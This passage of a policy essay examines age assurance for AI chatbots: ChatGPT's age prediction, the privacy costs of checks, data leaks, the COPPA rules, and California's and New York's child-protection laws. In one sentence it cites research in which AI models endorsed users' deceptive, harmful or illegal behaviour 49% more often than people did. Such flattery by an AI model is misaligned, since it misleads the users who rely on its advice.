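The main working example is ChatGPT, where OpenAI began to introduce age prediction on 20 January 2026. The system considers the account's age, the times of day it is used, patterns of use over time, and the age the user gave. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics of conversation. If the system predicts that a user may be under 18, the account moves into ChatGPT for Teens, a restricted version that OpenAI launched in August. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI applies this version to every minor it can detect. An account can be moved even if the user entered an adult birth date, and even after months of using the adult version.

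When the system is unsure of a user's age, OpenAI applies the safer version. This is the reverse of the rule in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, and it means the system misclassifies fewer minors and more adults. The size of this shift depends on how sure the system must be that a user is an adult, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

An adult the system moves by mistake receives an email and can appeal through Persona with a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country (Italy may require both). A selfie quickly solves the problem for a 45-year-old teacher who uses ChatGPT late at night to make quizzes. It may not help a 19-year-old student, because his age is as hard to judge from his face as from his typing. In the Australian trial, Persona was among the companies whose systems used buffers and asked for further proof when an estimate fell too close to the age limit,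 so he may well need to show his passport.

Once a user has verified that they are an adult, OpenAI stops running age predictions on the account. This is fair to the adult, but the system will not detect a child who later uses the account. Predictions based on an account's history are also of little use when someone uses ChatGPT without signing in.

OpenAI has described the signals, the default and the appeal, but without giving an error rate. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the system misses 5% of minors or 50%, or how many adults it has moved by mistake. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) warned that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle, and recommended parental controls as the most reliable option until prediction was ready. A count of successful appeals would partly measure the mistakes about adults, but would leave out those who never noticed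 the change or didn't want to send a selfie.

Other providers' methods vary widely. Snap, which runs Snapchat, also estimates age from behaviour. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part A* at first reported that Snap used biometric information, but later corrected this. The four companion services that Australia's regulator examined relied mainly on self-declaration. From January 2027, assistants downloaded as apps in California will at least have to request the age signal.

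### Why the share of minors matters

Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users, of whom 100 are minors, and a classifier flags 90% of the minors and 10% of the adults. These numbers are invented. The classifier flags 90 minors and 90 of the 900 adults, so half of the people it flags are adults. Of the 820 users it doesn't flag, 10, or 1.2%, are minors.

A provider could truthfully advertise this classifier as 90% accurate, and an adult might take that to mean that nine out of ten flagged users are minors. The figure is only half because there are nine times as many adults as minors, so a small fraction of the adults is as large a group as nearly all of the minors. In general, the share of flagged users who are adults is

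(1 − s) × f / (s × r + (1 − s) × f)

where s is the share of minors among all users, r is the share of minors that the classifier flags, and f is the share of adults that it flags. The same classifier gives very different results on services with different users:

| Minors among 1,000 users | Minors flagged | Adults flagged | Adults as a share of those flagged | Minors as a share of those not flagged |
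|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 92% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 400 | 360 | 60 | 14% | 6.9% |

The first row might represent an assistant for accountants, and the last a role-play app that is popular in schools. Even if a better classifier flagged 95% of minors and only 5% of adults, about 84% of the people it flagged on the accountants' assistant would still be adults. On the role-play app, only 14% of the people flagged by the worse classifier would be adults.

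The same calculation applies to Zhang and colleagues' results. Their system flagged about 6% of the adults, which mattered little when half of the speakers were minors, because 94% of those flagged were minors. If only 10% were minors, the system would flag about 90 minors and 56 adults in every 1,000 users, so only 62% of those flagged would be minors.

A provider can't tell from stated ages what share of its users are minors, because many minors have given a false age. But it can estimate the share by testing the classifier on volunteers whose ages it has checked, then using the measured error rates to correct the number of users flagged. If the classifier flags 90% of minors and 10% of adults, and it flags 180 of 1,000 users, about 100 of the 1,000 are minors. This works only if the volunteers write and behave like the other users, and teenagers who agree to an age check may not be the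 ones who lie about their age.

Appeals correct some errors about adults but also let some minors through. Suppose all 180 flagged users appeal by taking a selfie, and the facial check passes 90% of the adults and 10% of the minors. The number of adults stuck in the restricted version falls from 90 to 9, but nine of the flagged minors also pass, so the number of minors with the adult version rises from 10 to 19. If the provider accepted only identity documents, fewer minors could get through, but each of the 90 adults would have to hand over a passport or driving licence to correct the provider's mistake.

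## What age checks cost in privacy

An adult who sends in a passport to correct a provider's mistake loses some privacy. So does an adult whom the provider classifies correctly, if its software had to study her conversations to do it. Age checks can have four separate costs:

- *Collection*: someone obtains a copy of the user's identity document or an image of their face.
- *Profiling*: software draws conclusions about the user from what they write and when.
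- *Loss of anonymity*: a real person becomes linked to an account, and so to its conversations.
- *Leaks*: the data reaches people to whom the user never agreed to show it.

| Method | Collection | Profiling | Loss of anonymity | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document | Document, often with a selfie | None needed | High, unless the provider never sees the name | Documents and faces |
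| Facial estimation | Photo | None needed | Low, if the checker deletes the photo | Faces |
| Age inference | Nothing new | Every user | Low on its own | Conversations and guessed ages |
| Age signal | Age or birth date, entered at setup | None needed | Low | Ages or age brackets |

### Documents, faces and names

A passport shows more than its holder's age. According to OpenAI, Persona, the company that checks ages for ChatGPT, lets users cover the number on a document but requires the name, birth date and photo to be visible. If a thief steals this information, the user can't change her face or birth date as she could a password.

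Estimating age from a photo doesn't require the user's name, but a photo clear enough to show someone's age is usually clear enough for face recognition software to match it to other photos. The user has to trust that nobody will use the photo to identify them.

Anonymity matters more for an assistant than for most websites, because people ask it things they would not ask under their own names, such as whether a husband's behaviour counts as abuse. Altman wants conversations with AI to have the kind of legal protection that conversations with doctors and lawyers have, but in 2025 he was still asking policymakers for it. Without that protection, a court may order a provider to hand over conversations, and a verified identity makes it easier to show whose they are.

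The date of birth that Persona may send OpenAI reveals much less than a name would, but it can still help identify someone. In a city of a million people, with ages spread evenly up to 80, only about 34 people share any one date of birth. If one of them has told the assistant that she is a nurse with twins, the provider can probably identify her.

### Inference asks for nothing but studies everyone

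In the earlier example of 1,000 users, age inference software has to profile 900 adults to look for 100 minors. Most users never notice it, so it seems like the least intrusive method.

Even the list of general topics that ChatGPT's system may consider can be sensitive if it includes miscarriage, debt and divorce. Many users have told nobody else about these problems. McBain and colleagues found the same pattern among young people who asked chatbots for advice about their feelings.

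Age inference needs a history of the person's behaviour and attaches a label to their account, whereas an assistant can answer a question about a rash without drawing any lasting conclusion about who asked. Inference is still less intrusive for an assistant's provider than it would be for a telephone company, because the provider's software has to read each message anyway to answer it.

The label can also affect a company's revenue. According to *Explaining COPPA* (Rijo, 2026), OpenAI shows no advertisements to accounts in ChatGPT for Teens, and Google turns off personalised advertising for accounts its age model judges to be minors'. Both policies protect children, but they also mean that a company earns less from an adult it mistakes for a minor. This gives the company a reason to tune its system to classify fewer users as minors.

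Mistaking an adult for a minor could expose the adult's private life. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents and, if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities. An adult whom the system takes for a 16-year-old might confide in ChatGPT without knowing that this policy applies to her.

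A provider can infer age without using what people write. According to EFF, the messaging platform Discord uses the age of the account, device and activity data, and broader patterns on the platform. An assistant could similarly use only the times at which people write, but it would probably make more mistakes than if it also used what they write.

On its help page, OpenAI suggests that adults who want to stop being profiled send Persona a selfie or an identity document, if their account has that option. That means sharing more personal data to avoid profiling. The page also gives an email address for objections.

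### Leaks, and a sale

Discord also provides the best-known example of a leak. In the autumn of 2025, an intruder gained access to customer service data and tried to extort a ransom. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) identified about 70,000 users worldwide whose ID photos the intruder may have obtained. Discord named the contractor involved as 5CA, which had used the photos to review appeals about age. (5CA denied that anyone had hacked its own systems.)

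Social media posts put the number of stolen images at over two million, but a Discord spokesperson called such figures inaccurate, according to The Express Tribune's *Discord notifies 70,000 users after third-party data breach exposes government ID images*. Discord's own figure of 70,000 is better supported, though not independent, and it counts users rather than images.

Many of those users presumably sent their documents because Discord had judged them too young. Adults whom an age check gets wrong can usually appeal by sending identification, so a less accurate check creates a larger collection of identity documents that could be stolen.

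The size of the collection also depends on how long the checker keeps each document. If 10,000 people a day each send one in, a checker that deletes each document after seven days holds about 70,000 at any time, as many as there were users in the Discord case. It would hold about 400 if it deleted them after an hour, and 3.65 million if it kept them for a year.

Persona, which ChatGPT also relies on, had a less serious exposure in 2026, when the code behind its web pages turned up online. Fortune (2026) reports that Discord had tested Persona on a small number of users for less than a month, and that the partnership had ended before the code was found. Discord said the test allowed users' information to be stored for up to seven days. The exposed code is not evidence that any user's documents leaked.

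Users can also lose control of their conversations without a break-in. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that a bidder has offered $10 million for a package that includes the app and the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts. According to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, the deal depends on a court order allowing the transfer of the chats without asking users again.

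*DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Justice Department's bankruptcy office asked for an independent privacy expert to advise the court. The office's filing quotes a Character.AI chatbot promising a user not to share anything "unless you give the okay". The office said the company's actual privacy policy was ambiguous and suggested that it could sell at least some users' chats.

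The court has since ordered the appointment of such an expert, according to North Carolina's attorney general, who joined 41 others in objecting to the sale. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the court should first establish whether the company had a legal right to collect the data.

Character.AI would have had many of these conversations even without trying to infer anyone's age. But a provider that needs months of chat history to judge age has one more reason to keep it, and whoever buys the company may get that history too.

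### How people react to checks

Some people avoid age checks by going elsewhere. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), David Lang and colleagues studied American states that began requiring age checks on pornography sites. Three months after the laws took effect, Google searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51%, while searches for the largest site that did not comply had risen by 48%. Searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another state, had risen by 24%.

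Those figures measure searches, so they don't show how many adults left or how many minors the laws kept out. A drop in visits by minors would be a success. The rise for the other site is harder to defend, because it suggests many people chose a site with fewer protections over showing identification. Someone who abandons an assistant could also switch to one with fewer protections, or run a freely downloadable model that has no age check.

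Other users may stay but stop asking certain questions. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when news broke of mass surveillance by the US government. Visits fell abruptly, by at least a fifth. Readers had only learned that someone might be watching; reading about terrorism was still legal, and nobody had asked them for identification.

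Fear of the security services is probably stronger than dislike of an age check, so this is only indirect evidence about assistants. But it suggests that a provider should not judge the harm from an age check by complaints alone. A man who decides not to ask about a lump because ChatGPT now has his date of birth won't appear in any count of appeals or cancelled accounts. To measure this effect, someone would have to compare what people ask before and after a check, which would itself mean studying their conversations.

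### Regulators pull in both directions

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the American company Luka to stop processing Italian users' data because its companion chatbot, Replika, did not check ages. The app asked new users for a name, an email address and a gender, and had no way to block those who said they were minors, although Luka said it excluded minors.

In 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) links the fine to inadequate age checks, but the authority also fined Luka for failing to identify a proper legal basis for using people's data and for an inadequate privacy notice. Luka had added an age check after the 2023 order, but the authority found that deficient too.

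The European Data Protection Board, which includes the data protection authorities of Italy and other EU countries, issued a statement on age assurance in February 2025. The board accepts that some services need to check ages, but asks them to choose a method proportionate to the risk and to process only the information they need. A service that only needs to know whether someone is over 18 should not learn their exact age. The board also says that age checks should not give services new ways to identify, locate, profile or track people.

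These positions are compatible in principle, since Luka could have checked ages without collecting much data. They are harder to reconcile for a provider that infers age from users' habits, because that is a kind of profiling. The provider could reply that the alternative is to ask everyone for a document, and that the board wants the less intrusive option. Reasonable regulators could disagree about whether analyzing users' habits is less intrusive than photographing their faces.

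In the United States, COPPA generally requires a covered service to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information, including photos, from a child under 13. An assistant that asks every user for a selfie to check their age will collect some children's photos before it can identify which users need that consent. Leaders of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acknowledged this "chicken-versus-egg" problem at a workshop in January 2026, according to Cooley's *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Discretion Policy to Incentivize Use of Age Verification* (2026).

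In February, the FTC said in its *COPPA* policy statement that it will not take action against a general or mixed-audience service for collecting personal information without parental consent in order to determine age. To qualify, the service must use the information only for that purpose, delete it promptly, protect it, and explain the collection in its privacy policy. It may share the information only with companies that promise in writing to do the same. It must also take reasonable steps to choose a method that is likely to be reasonably accurate, though the FTC gives no figure for accuracy.

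The statement covers inferring a user's age as well as checking documents and selfies, but its conditions fit inference less well. A provider can collect a selfie only to check age and then delete it. But it already keeps a user's conversations for other purposes, such as remembering what she asked last week, so it is unclear how "nothing else" would apply to them.

The exemption also ends once the provider has determined the user's age. In the FTC's example, a check identifies a user as 11 years old. The provider then has actual knowledge that the user is a child, and according to Cooley it may have to get a parent's consent or delete everything it has about the child.

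Getting a parent's consent can mean collecting still more data. Accepted methods include a payment card transaction, a check of the parent's government ID against a database, and a comparison of the parent's photo ID with a live picture. An operator that discloses nothing to third parties can instead get consent by email or text message, with a further step to confirm it.

Cooley lists other limits. The policy doesn't bind state attorneys general, who can enforce COPPA themselves, and it doesn't override state privacy laws such as Illinois's law on biometric data. It doesn't allow companies to train age-estimation software on children's photos. It also doesn't protect a company that keeps the data to catch repeat attempts, so a child who fails a facial check may be able to try again with a sibling's face.

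The policy is also a promise by the current commissioners, and later ones can withdraw it. The commission approved it by a vote of two to nothing, according to the FTC, and plans to review the COPPA rule itself. *US FTC getting closer to modifying COPPA rule* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that in March an adviser to the chairman said the agency was considering changes.

Better evidence may come from an inquiry into companion chatbots that the FTC opened in September 2025. It ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI) to explain, among other things, how they enforce age restrictions and how they use or share personal information from conversations. The FTC has not yet published a report, but in June 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that companies were cooperating and that he expected to publish "sometime next year". He said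 such studies usually take about five years, but the commission had chosen only a few firms so that it could report before the industry changed beyond recognition.

Some critics want lawmakers to stop pushing for age checks. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts age verification among the ineffective ideas that legislators have copied from social media. Ambrose, who works for a technology policy think tank, prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Parental controls don't require checking every adult's age, but they don't protect a child whose parents never turn them on.

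### Reducing the cost

Deletion is the simplest remedy. Persona deletes ChatGPT users' selfies and documents within seven days of a check, which limits how much a thief can find. But users can't confirm the deletion, and a deletion rule has to cover every copy, including one attached to a customer service ticket. A court can also override a company's promise to delete data. In May 2025, a federal court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and the order applied to new conversations until late September.

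When OpenAI uses Persona to check ages, Persona sees a user's passport and OpenAI keeps her conversations, so an intruder would have to break into both companies to link the two. But one checker may serve hundreds of websites, which makes it a more attractive target and may let it see which of those sites a person uses. Documents handed to a contractor can also leak, as they did in the Discord case.

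Providers can ask for an age bracket instead of a birth date, as California's age signal does. In the city of a million people, "18 or over" describes more than 700,000 people, compared with 34 for a date of birth. But a change of bracket can reveal a birthday. An app that receives "16 to 17" on 2 May and "18 and over" on 3 May can work out the user's exact date of birth. Every app that requests the signal, including one with bad intentions, also learns which users are children.

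The most private option is a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that proves a statement is true without revealing anything else. A simpler calculation shows how to prove that someone is over 18 without revealing their age. It uses a hash function, which turns one number into another and is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.

Suppose a government office puts a secret number on a 30-year-old's phone. The office hashes the secret 30 times, once for each year of her age, and signs the result. To prove that she is at least 18, her phone hashes the secret 12 times and sends the output to a website, along with the signed result. The website hashes that output 18 more times. If the result matches the signed one, she must be at least 18. The website can't work backwards to the secret, so it can't tell whether she is 30 or 80. A 17-year-old's signed result is only 17 hashes from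 his secret, so he would have to undo a hash to pass.

This version has a flaw. The signed result is the same every time, so two websites could compare notes and discover that they have the same visitor. A full zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing that a valid signature exists without showing the signature. With an assistant, it would work like this:

1. An issuer, such as a government office or a bank, checks an adult's identity once and puts a signed credential containing her date of birth on her phone.
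2. The assistant's provider asks whether she is 18 or over, and sends a random number that it will use only once.
3. Her phone produces a proof that the credential has a genuine signature, that it belongs to this phone, and that the date of birth in it is at least 18 years ago. The proof incorporates the random number, so nobody can copy it and use it again.
4. The provider checks the proof with the issuer's public key, which anyone can look up. It learns that she is an adult but not her name or birth date.

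The issuer takes no part after the first step, so it doesn't find out that she uses an assistant.

Google added proofs of this kind to its Wallet app in 2025 and published the code for others to use, but ChatGPT still uses Persona for age checks. The European Commission released a blueprint for an age-checking app in July 2025, which Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain agreed to pilot. The app's basic method gives each phone a batch of single-use proofs so that websites can't match them, and zero-knowledge proofs are a further step. French rules require pornography sites to offer at least one method that hides the site being visited from the checker and the visitor's identity from the site.

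Even a perfect proof has the same gaps as the document check it starts from, and it excludes adults who have no suitable phone. An adult could also sell proofs to hundreds of teenagers, and the anonymity that protects honest users would keep the provider from noticing that all the proofs came from one phone. Designers can reduce such sales by limiting how many proofs a phone produces in a day.

The proof also protects privacy only during the age check. Someone who signs in with her work email, pays by card and talks about her children by name is not anonymous to the provider, no matter how little her phone revealed about her age. The proof helps most when someone would otherwise use the assistant without an account, perhaps to ask a single question she doesn't want linked to her.

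## Protecting every user as if a child

A provider can protect minors without checking anyone's passport or studying anyone's conversations if it gives every user the protections it would give a 13-year-old. A *child-safe default* is a set of protections for minors that applies to every user who has not proved they are an adult. It can be a *removable default*, which lasts until the user proves their age, or a *universal default*, which applies to everyone permanently, with no age check. The child-resistant cap on an aspirin bottle works like a universal default, since even buyers who live alone get one.

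An adult who dislikes the restrictions can lift them under a removable default by giving up some privacy. Under a universal default, she keeps her privacy but cannot lift the restrictions. In 2026, several American states passed laws that require providers to check ages, adopt one of these defaults, or choose between the two.

### California's Adam's Law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law (SB 1119) on 10 September 2026. The law requires the provider of a companion chatbot either to determine each user's age or to apply its protections for children, meaning anyone under 18, to all users (enacted text published by CalMatters, 2026). To determine age, the provider uses the age signal or, if the signal is inconclusive, a method that meets the standard in California's 2024 social media law.

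The law covers any AI system that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations, whether or not its provider sells it as a companion. Eichen and Leong expect this to include some general-purpose chatbots. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a staff analysis of an earlier version, names ChatGPT and Gemini as systems that can be companion chatbots.

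The main protections begin on 1 July 2027:

- The chatbot doesn't carry memories from one conversation to the next. Users aged 16 and 17 can have this feature if the provider has controls that keep it from weakening the other safeguards.
- A session lasts at most one hour, and a user can spend at most two hours a day with the provider's chatbots.
- The chatbot sends no push notifications.
- The provider takes reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest, claiming to be human or to have emotions, encouraging reliance on it for emotional support, flattering the user excessively, or trying to diagnose or treat an illness.
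- If there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, the provider notifies a linked parent or gives the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

Only a parent can change the settings for memory, time and notifications. If the provider has chosen to protect everyone, it can't relax those settings for a user unless it actually knows that the user is not a child. A 45-year-old freelance translator using an assistant on the web that doesn't check ages might start work at nine and reach her daily limit at eleven. To continue, she has to show the provider that she is an adult, so these settings become defaults that adults can remove. If she used the app instead, the provider would probably already have her age bracket from her phone. The option not to check ages therefore matters most on the web.

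A provider can also exclude minors. It must then check users' ages and publish how it does so, but it avoids most of the other duties.

The legislature dropped a broader duty before enacting the law. Official summaries of earlier versions describe a duty to ensure that a chatbot "does not pose an unreasonable risk of a covered harm to a minor", where covered harms included physical injury and severe psychological harm. Neither the final summary nor the enacted text contains this duty. It would have worked much like design defect law, because a court could have applied it to a dangerous feature that the statute did not list. The enacted law instead requires the provider to assess risks to children and take reasonable measures against the ones it identifies. This protects children less against risks the provider overlooks, though families can still sue under ordinary liability law.

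The enacted law requires a provider to assess risks before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. Earlier versions required an assessment every year, and Xinhua mistakenly described the final law as doing the same. Providers must also have an independent audit every two years, with the first due by 1 January 2029 for chatbots already on the market. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt from audits until 2032.

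### New York's ban on unsafe features

New York's legislature passed its own bill unanimously in June, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigned for it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), by default bars a provider from offering a user any of twelve "unsafe" features unless it has used a permitted method to determine that the user is not a minor. Despite its title, the law applies to almost any generative AI system that holds a conversation, with exceptions for customer service, internal business tools, and research or technical tools that can't discuss anything else.

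Few people would defend some of the twelve features, such as promoting self-harm or encouraging a child to keep the conversations secret, but others are normal behavior for many assistants. Without an age check, an assistant is not allowed to flatter the user, present anything as its personal opinion, play a human character, or ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions. It is also not allowed to use health or other personal information that the user gave it more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session.

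The law defines a "covered minor" as someone whom the provider actually knows to be a minor. Not asking users their age doesn't protect a provider, because the law also requires it to have used a permitted method to reach its conclusion. Fox Rothschild, a law firm, likewise reads the law as effectively requiring age assurance despite the "actual knowledge" wording. However, a provider that removed all twelve features for everyone would seem to need no age check.

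Until the attorney general issues detailed rules, a user's own statement of age counts only if the user claims to be a minor. A provider must offer more than one method of checking, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the provider. The provider may use the information it collects only for the check and must delete it immediately after the attempt, unless another law requires the provider to keep it. Persona deletes ChatGPT users' documents within seven days, which would be hard to reconcile with "immediately". The provider can presumably keep a record that a user is an adult, since otherwise it would have to repeat the check at every visit.

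New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to its final text. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) gives the date as 1 January, while *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the governor's office as saying "in the coming months". An earlier version, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), would have taken effect 180 days after becoming law, in late April.

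The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation. A court can also order a provider to destroy data it obtained unlawfully and any algorithm it trained on that data.

### Colorado and Congress

Colorado's 2026 chatbot law requires age estimation for any conversational AI service open to the public, according to Eichen and Leong. Based on draft rules that Colorado's attorney general released in August, they expect largely the same methods to meet both Colorado's and California's requirements.

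Congress has been working on national rules. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee advanced four child-safety bills covering chatbots and addictive design. The House had already passed a package that several senators called "toothless", and the two chambers would have to agree on a text before it could become law. Until then, providers have to sort users by state as well as by age. New York's law, for example, doesn't apply to a user who is physically in New Jersey.

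### Why protect everyone

A default that applies to every user also protects children whom age checks miss. The provider may mistake a nine-year-old on her father's tablet for an adult, but she is still protected if the assistant never encourages anyone to hide self-harm.

Protecting every user as if they were a child also removes a provider's reason to avoid learning users' ages. Under California's first chatbot law, in force since January 2026, a provider could avoid some duties by not knowing how old its users were.

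Adults may benefit too. The California committee's list of deaths in which a chatbot allegedly played a part includes a 23-year-old man. The committee also cites research in which AI models endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. Less flattery would probably improve the advice a 40-year-old gets about a quarrel with her sister. Oakland Privacy, a Californian group, asked the legislature to apply Adam's Law to all users, not only children.

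The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, another supporter, argued that strict default settings help parents who can't keep up with every new parental control. This is probably the best argument for defaults over optional controls, because a default protects a child even if the parent has never heard of the app.

### What the default costs

In its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council, a New York business group, called the New York bill a near-ban on minors' use of essential tools. It objected to a ban on words such as "I" and "me" and to a right for individuals to sue, neither of which is in the final law. It also objected that an AI tutor could not say "I think you did a great job on that answer", and the final law still bars personal opinions and flattery. The group warned that losing AI tutors would hurt poorer students most, because they are the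 least able to pay for a human one.

Supporters reply that the law removes certain features but still lets children use the assistant. Common Sense Media helped develop the bill, according to the New York State Senate, and its chief executive, James Steyer, told Yanes's newspaper that offering the features to children was "reckless endangerment". The reply is a good answer to the claim that the law is a ban, since an assistant can explain fractions without pretending to have feelings. It is a weaker answer for some ordinary uses that could fall within the banned features. A student learning Spanish may want the assistant to play a waiter in Madrid, and one with dyslexia may want it to remember from day to day that she needs short paragraphs.

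Under New York's law, adults also lose these features until they pass an age check. An adult with diabetes, for example, would have to explain his condition again each morning. He could get the assistant's memory back by proving his age, but he would give up some privacy to do so.

The downside for teenagers is harder to see because the protection is meant to help them. Suppose a 16-year-old asks whether a missed period could mean she is pregnant. A helpful assistant would tell her that it could and suggest a test. Under Adam's Law, a nervous provider might worry that this answer is an attempt to diagnose her. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies similarly objected that the ban on diagnosis and treatment does not separate harmful conduct from ordinary, good-faith conversation.

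Adam's Law expressly allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect, bullying and other unsafe circumstances. It doesn't ban information about contraception or sexual orientation, but it doesn't give providers the same assurance about those subjects. A 15-year-old boy who hasn't told his parents that he is gay may also be reluctant to link his account to a parent's, which is the only way he can lift the two-hour limit.

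Restrictions can also lead providers to exclude minors. In 2025 Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill that would have barred companion chatbots for minors if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour. He feared that the bill could unintentionally cause a total ban on their use by minors. Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18 the same year, after several lawsuits. A teenager who used it mainly to practise Spanish would lose much more from exclusion than from a time limit.

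Small providers pay more per user. Suppose, for illustration, that age checks and legal review cost $300,000 to set up. A company with 30 million users pays one cent per user, while a company with 10,000 users pays $30. American Innovators Network, which represents startups, made this argument about audits and risk assessments. The legislature addressed part of it by exempting smaller companies from audits until 2032. Protecting every user as a child by default may suit small providers, because it avoids the expense of age checks.

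TechNet, a technology trade association, objected that the same time limits would apply to a companion app and to a general assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork. The objection is fair, because two hours with a flirtatious companion character and two hours with a chemistry tutor don't carry the same risk. A parent can raise the limit for the tutor, but then the protection again depends on whether the parent pays attention.

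A universal default meets only some of the objections to mandatory age checks. It answers EFF's concern about privacy but not its concern about free speech. Ambrose's preference for safeguards aimed at documented harms is compatible with a universal default that covers a few dangerous features, but not with one that gives every adult a two-hour limit.

### What the Constitution allows

The First Amendment restricts governments, so a private provider is free to treat all its users as children. A state that tried to require this would have to contend with *Butler v. Michigan* (1957). Michigan had a law against distributing books that might corrupt the young, and it convicted Alfred Butler under that law for selling a novel to an adult police officer. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. Justice Frankfurter wrote that the law would "burn the house to roast the pig" because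 it left adults with only what was fit for children.

A state has more freedom when it restricts only minors. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a lunch-counter owner who had sold "girlie" magazines to a 16-year-old, although adults could lawfully buy them. A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is young, but most websites in the 1990s had no practical way to check ages. A federal ban on sending indecent material to minors online would therefore have silenced much lawful speech between adults, which was one reason the court struck it down in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997).

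The court took a different view of age checks in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), upholding by six votes to three a Texas law that requires age verification on sites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The majority reasoned that minors have no right to such material and that adults have no right to get it without proving their age. It therefore applied *intermediate scrutiny*, under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The dissenters wanted *strict scrutiny*, which generally requires the state to use the least restrictive means that would work.

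*Paxton* gives New York good support for keeping sexually explicit conversation from users who haven't passed an age check, but much weaker support for the rest of the list, because minors have a right to most speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. Justice Scalia wrote that a state's legitimate power to protect children does not include a "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed". A chatbot's opinion of a poem is closer to the ideas in a video game than to pornography.

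States can reply that a chatbot's output may not be protected speech. The California committee cites Justice Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media moderation. She suggested that constitutional protection may weaken when an AI system, rather than a person, makes the expressive choice. Committee staff concluded that a state may restrict AI that operates on its own, at least until a court rules otherwise. But users also have rights as listeners, and staff admitted that it is unclear how far courts will extend a child's right to information to machine-generated text.

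The staff also argued that the bill mostly targeted things a human adult could be prosecuted or sued for saying to a child. That is true of sexual messages, but not of lavish praise or of talking to a child for just over an hour. Time limits may still be easier to defend, because they apply whatever the conversation is about, and courts are usually more lenient towards rules that don't depend on content.

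If a court strikes down one provision of either state's law, the rest can remain in force. A provider could successfully challenge the provision on flattery and still have to keep its assistant from encouraging self-harm.

### When a likely adult should get a child's protections

A provider that doesn't know a user's age can mistakenly restrict an adult or leave a minor unprotected. Let p be the chance that the user is a minor (in the risk-utility formula, p stood for the chance of an injury). Let C be the harm of restricting an adult. Let H be the harm of leaving a minor unprotected, minus any benefit the minor would lose by being protected.

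If the provider protects the user, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C, because the mistake matters only if the user is an adult. If it doesn't, the expected cost is p × H. Protection is better when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

p > C / (C + H)

In the earlier example of 1,000 users, 100 of them minors, p was 50% for a user the age classifier flagged and 1.2% for one it didn't. The table gives the total cost of three policies in multiples of C.

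| Harm to an unprotected minor (H) | Protect if p is above | Protect nobody | Protect flagged users | Protect everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of C | 67% | **50** | 95 | 900 |
| 20 times C | 4.8% | 2,000 | **290** | 900 |
| 200 times C | 0.5% | 20,000 | 2,090 | **900** |

When H is 20 times C, protecting the flagged users gives a total of 290, the lowest in the row. The 90 restricted adults account for 90 of that, and the 10 missed minors account for 200. When H is 200 times C, the missed minors alone account for 2,000, so it is better to restrict all 900 adults. When H is half of C, even a flagged user should get the ordinary version.

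The provider doesn't need exact figures to use the rule. In this example, protecting only flagged users produces the smallest total loss whenever H is between 1 and 81 times C. Two people who estimate a feature's ratio of H to C at 10 and 50 can therefore agree on that policy.

A provider's costs may differ greatly from society's. Suppose that restricting an adult costs the provider $1 in lost revenue, and that exposing a minor carries a 1% chance of New York's $25,000 penalty, for an expected cost of $250. The provider then saves money by restricting any user whose chance of being a minor is above 1/251, or 0.4%, so it will restrict everybody. Neither state's law fines a provider for refusing to answer a reasonable question from an adult or a teenager, so the penalties make over-restriction more attractive than it should be.

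### Setting the default feature by feature

Each feature needs its own answer, because H and C vary so much between features. Nobody has measured either well, so the following choices are judgements.

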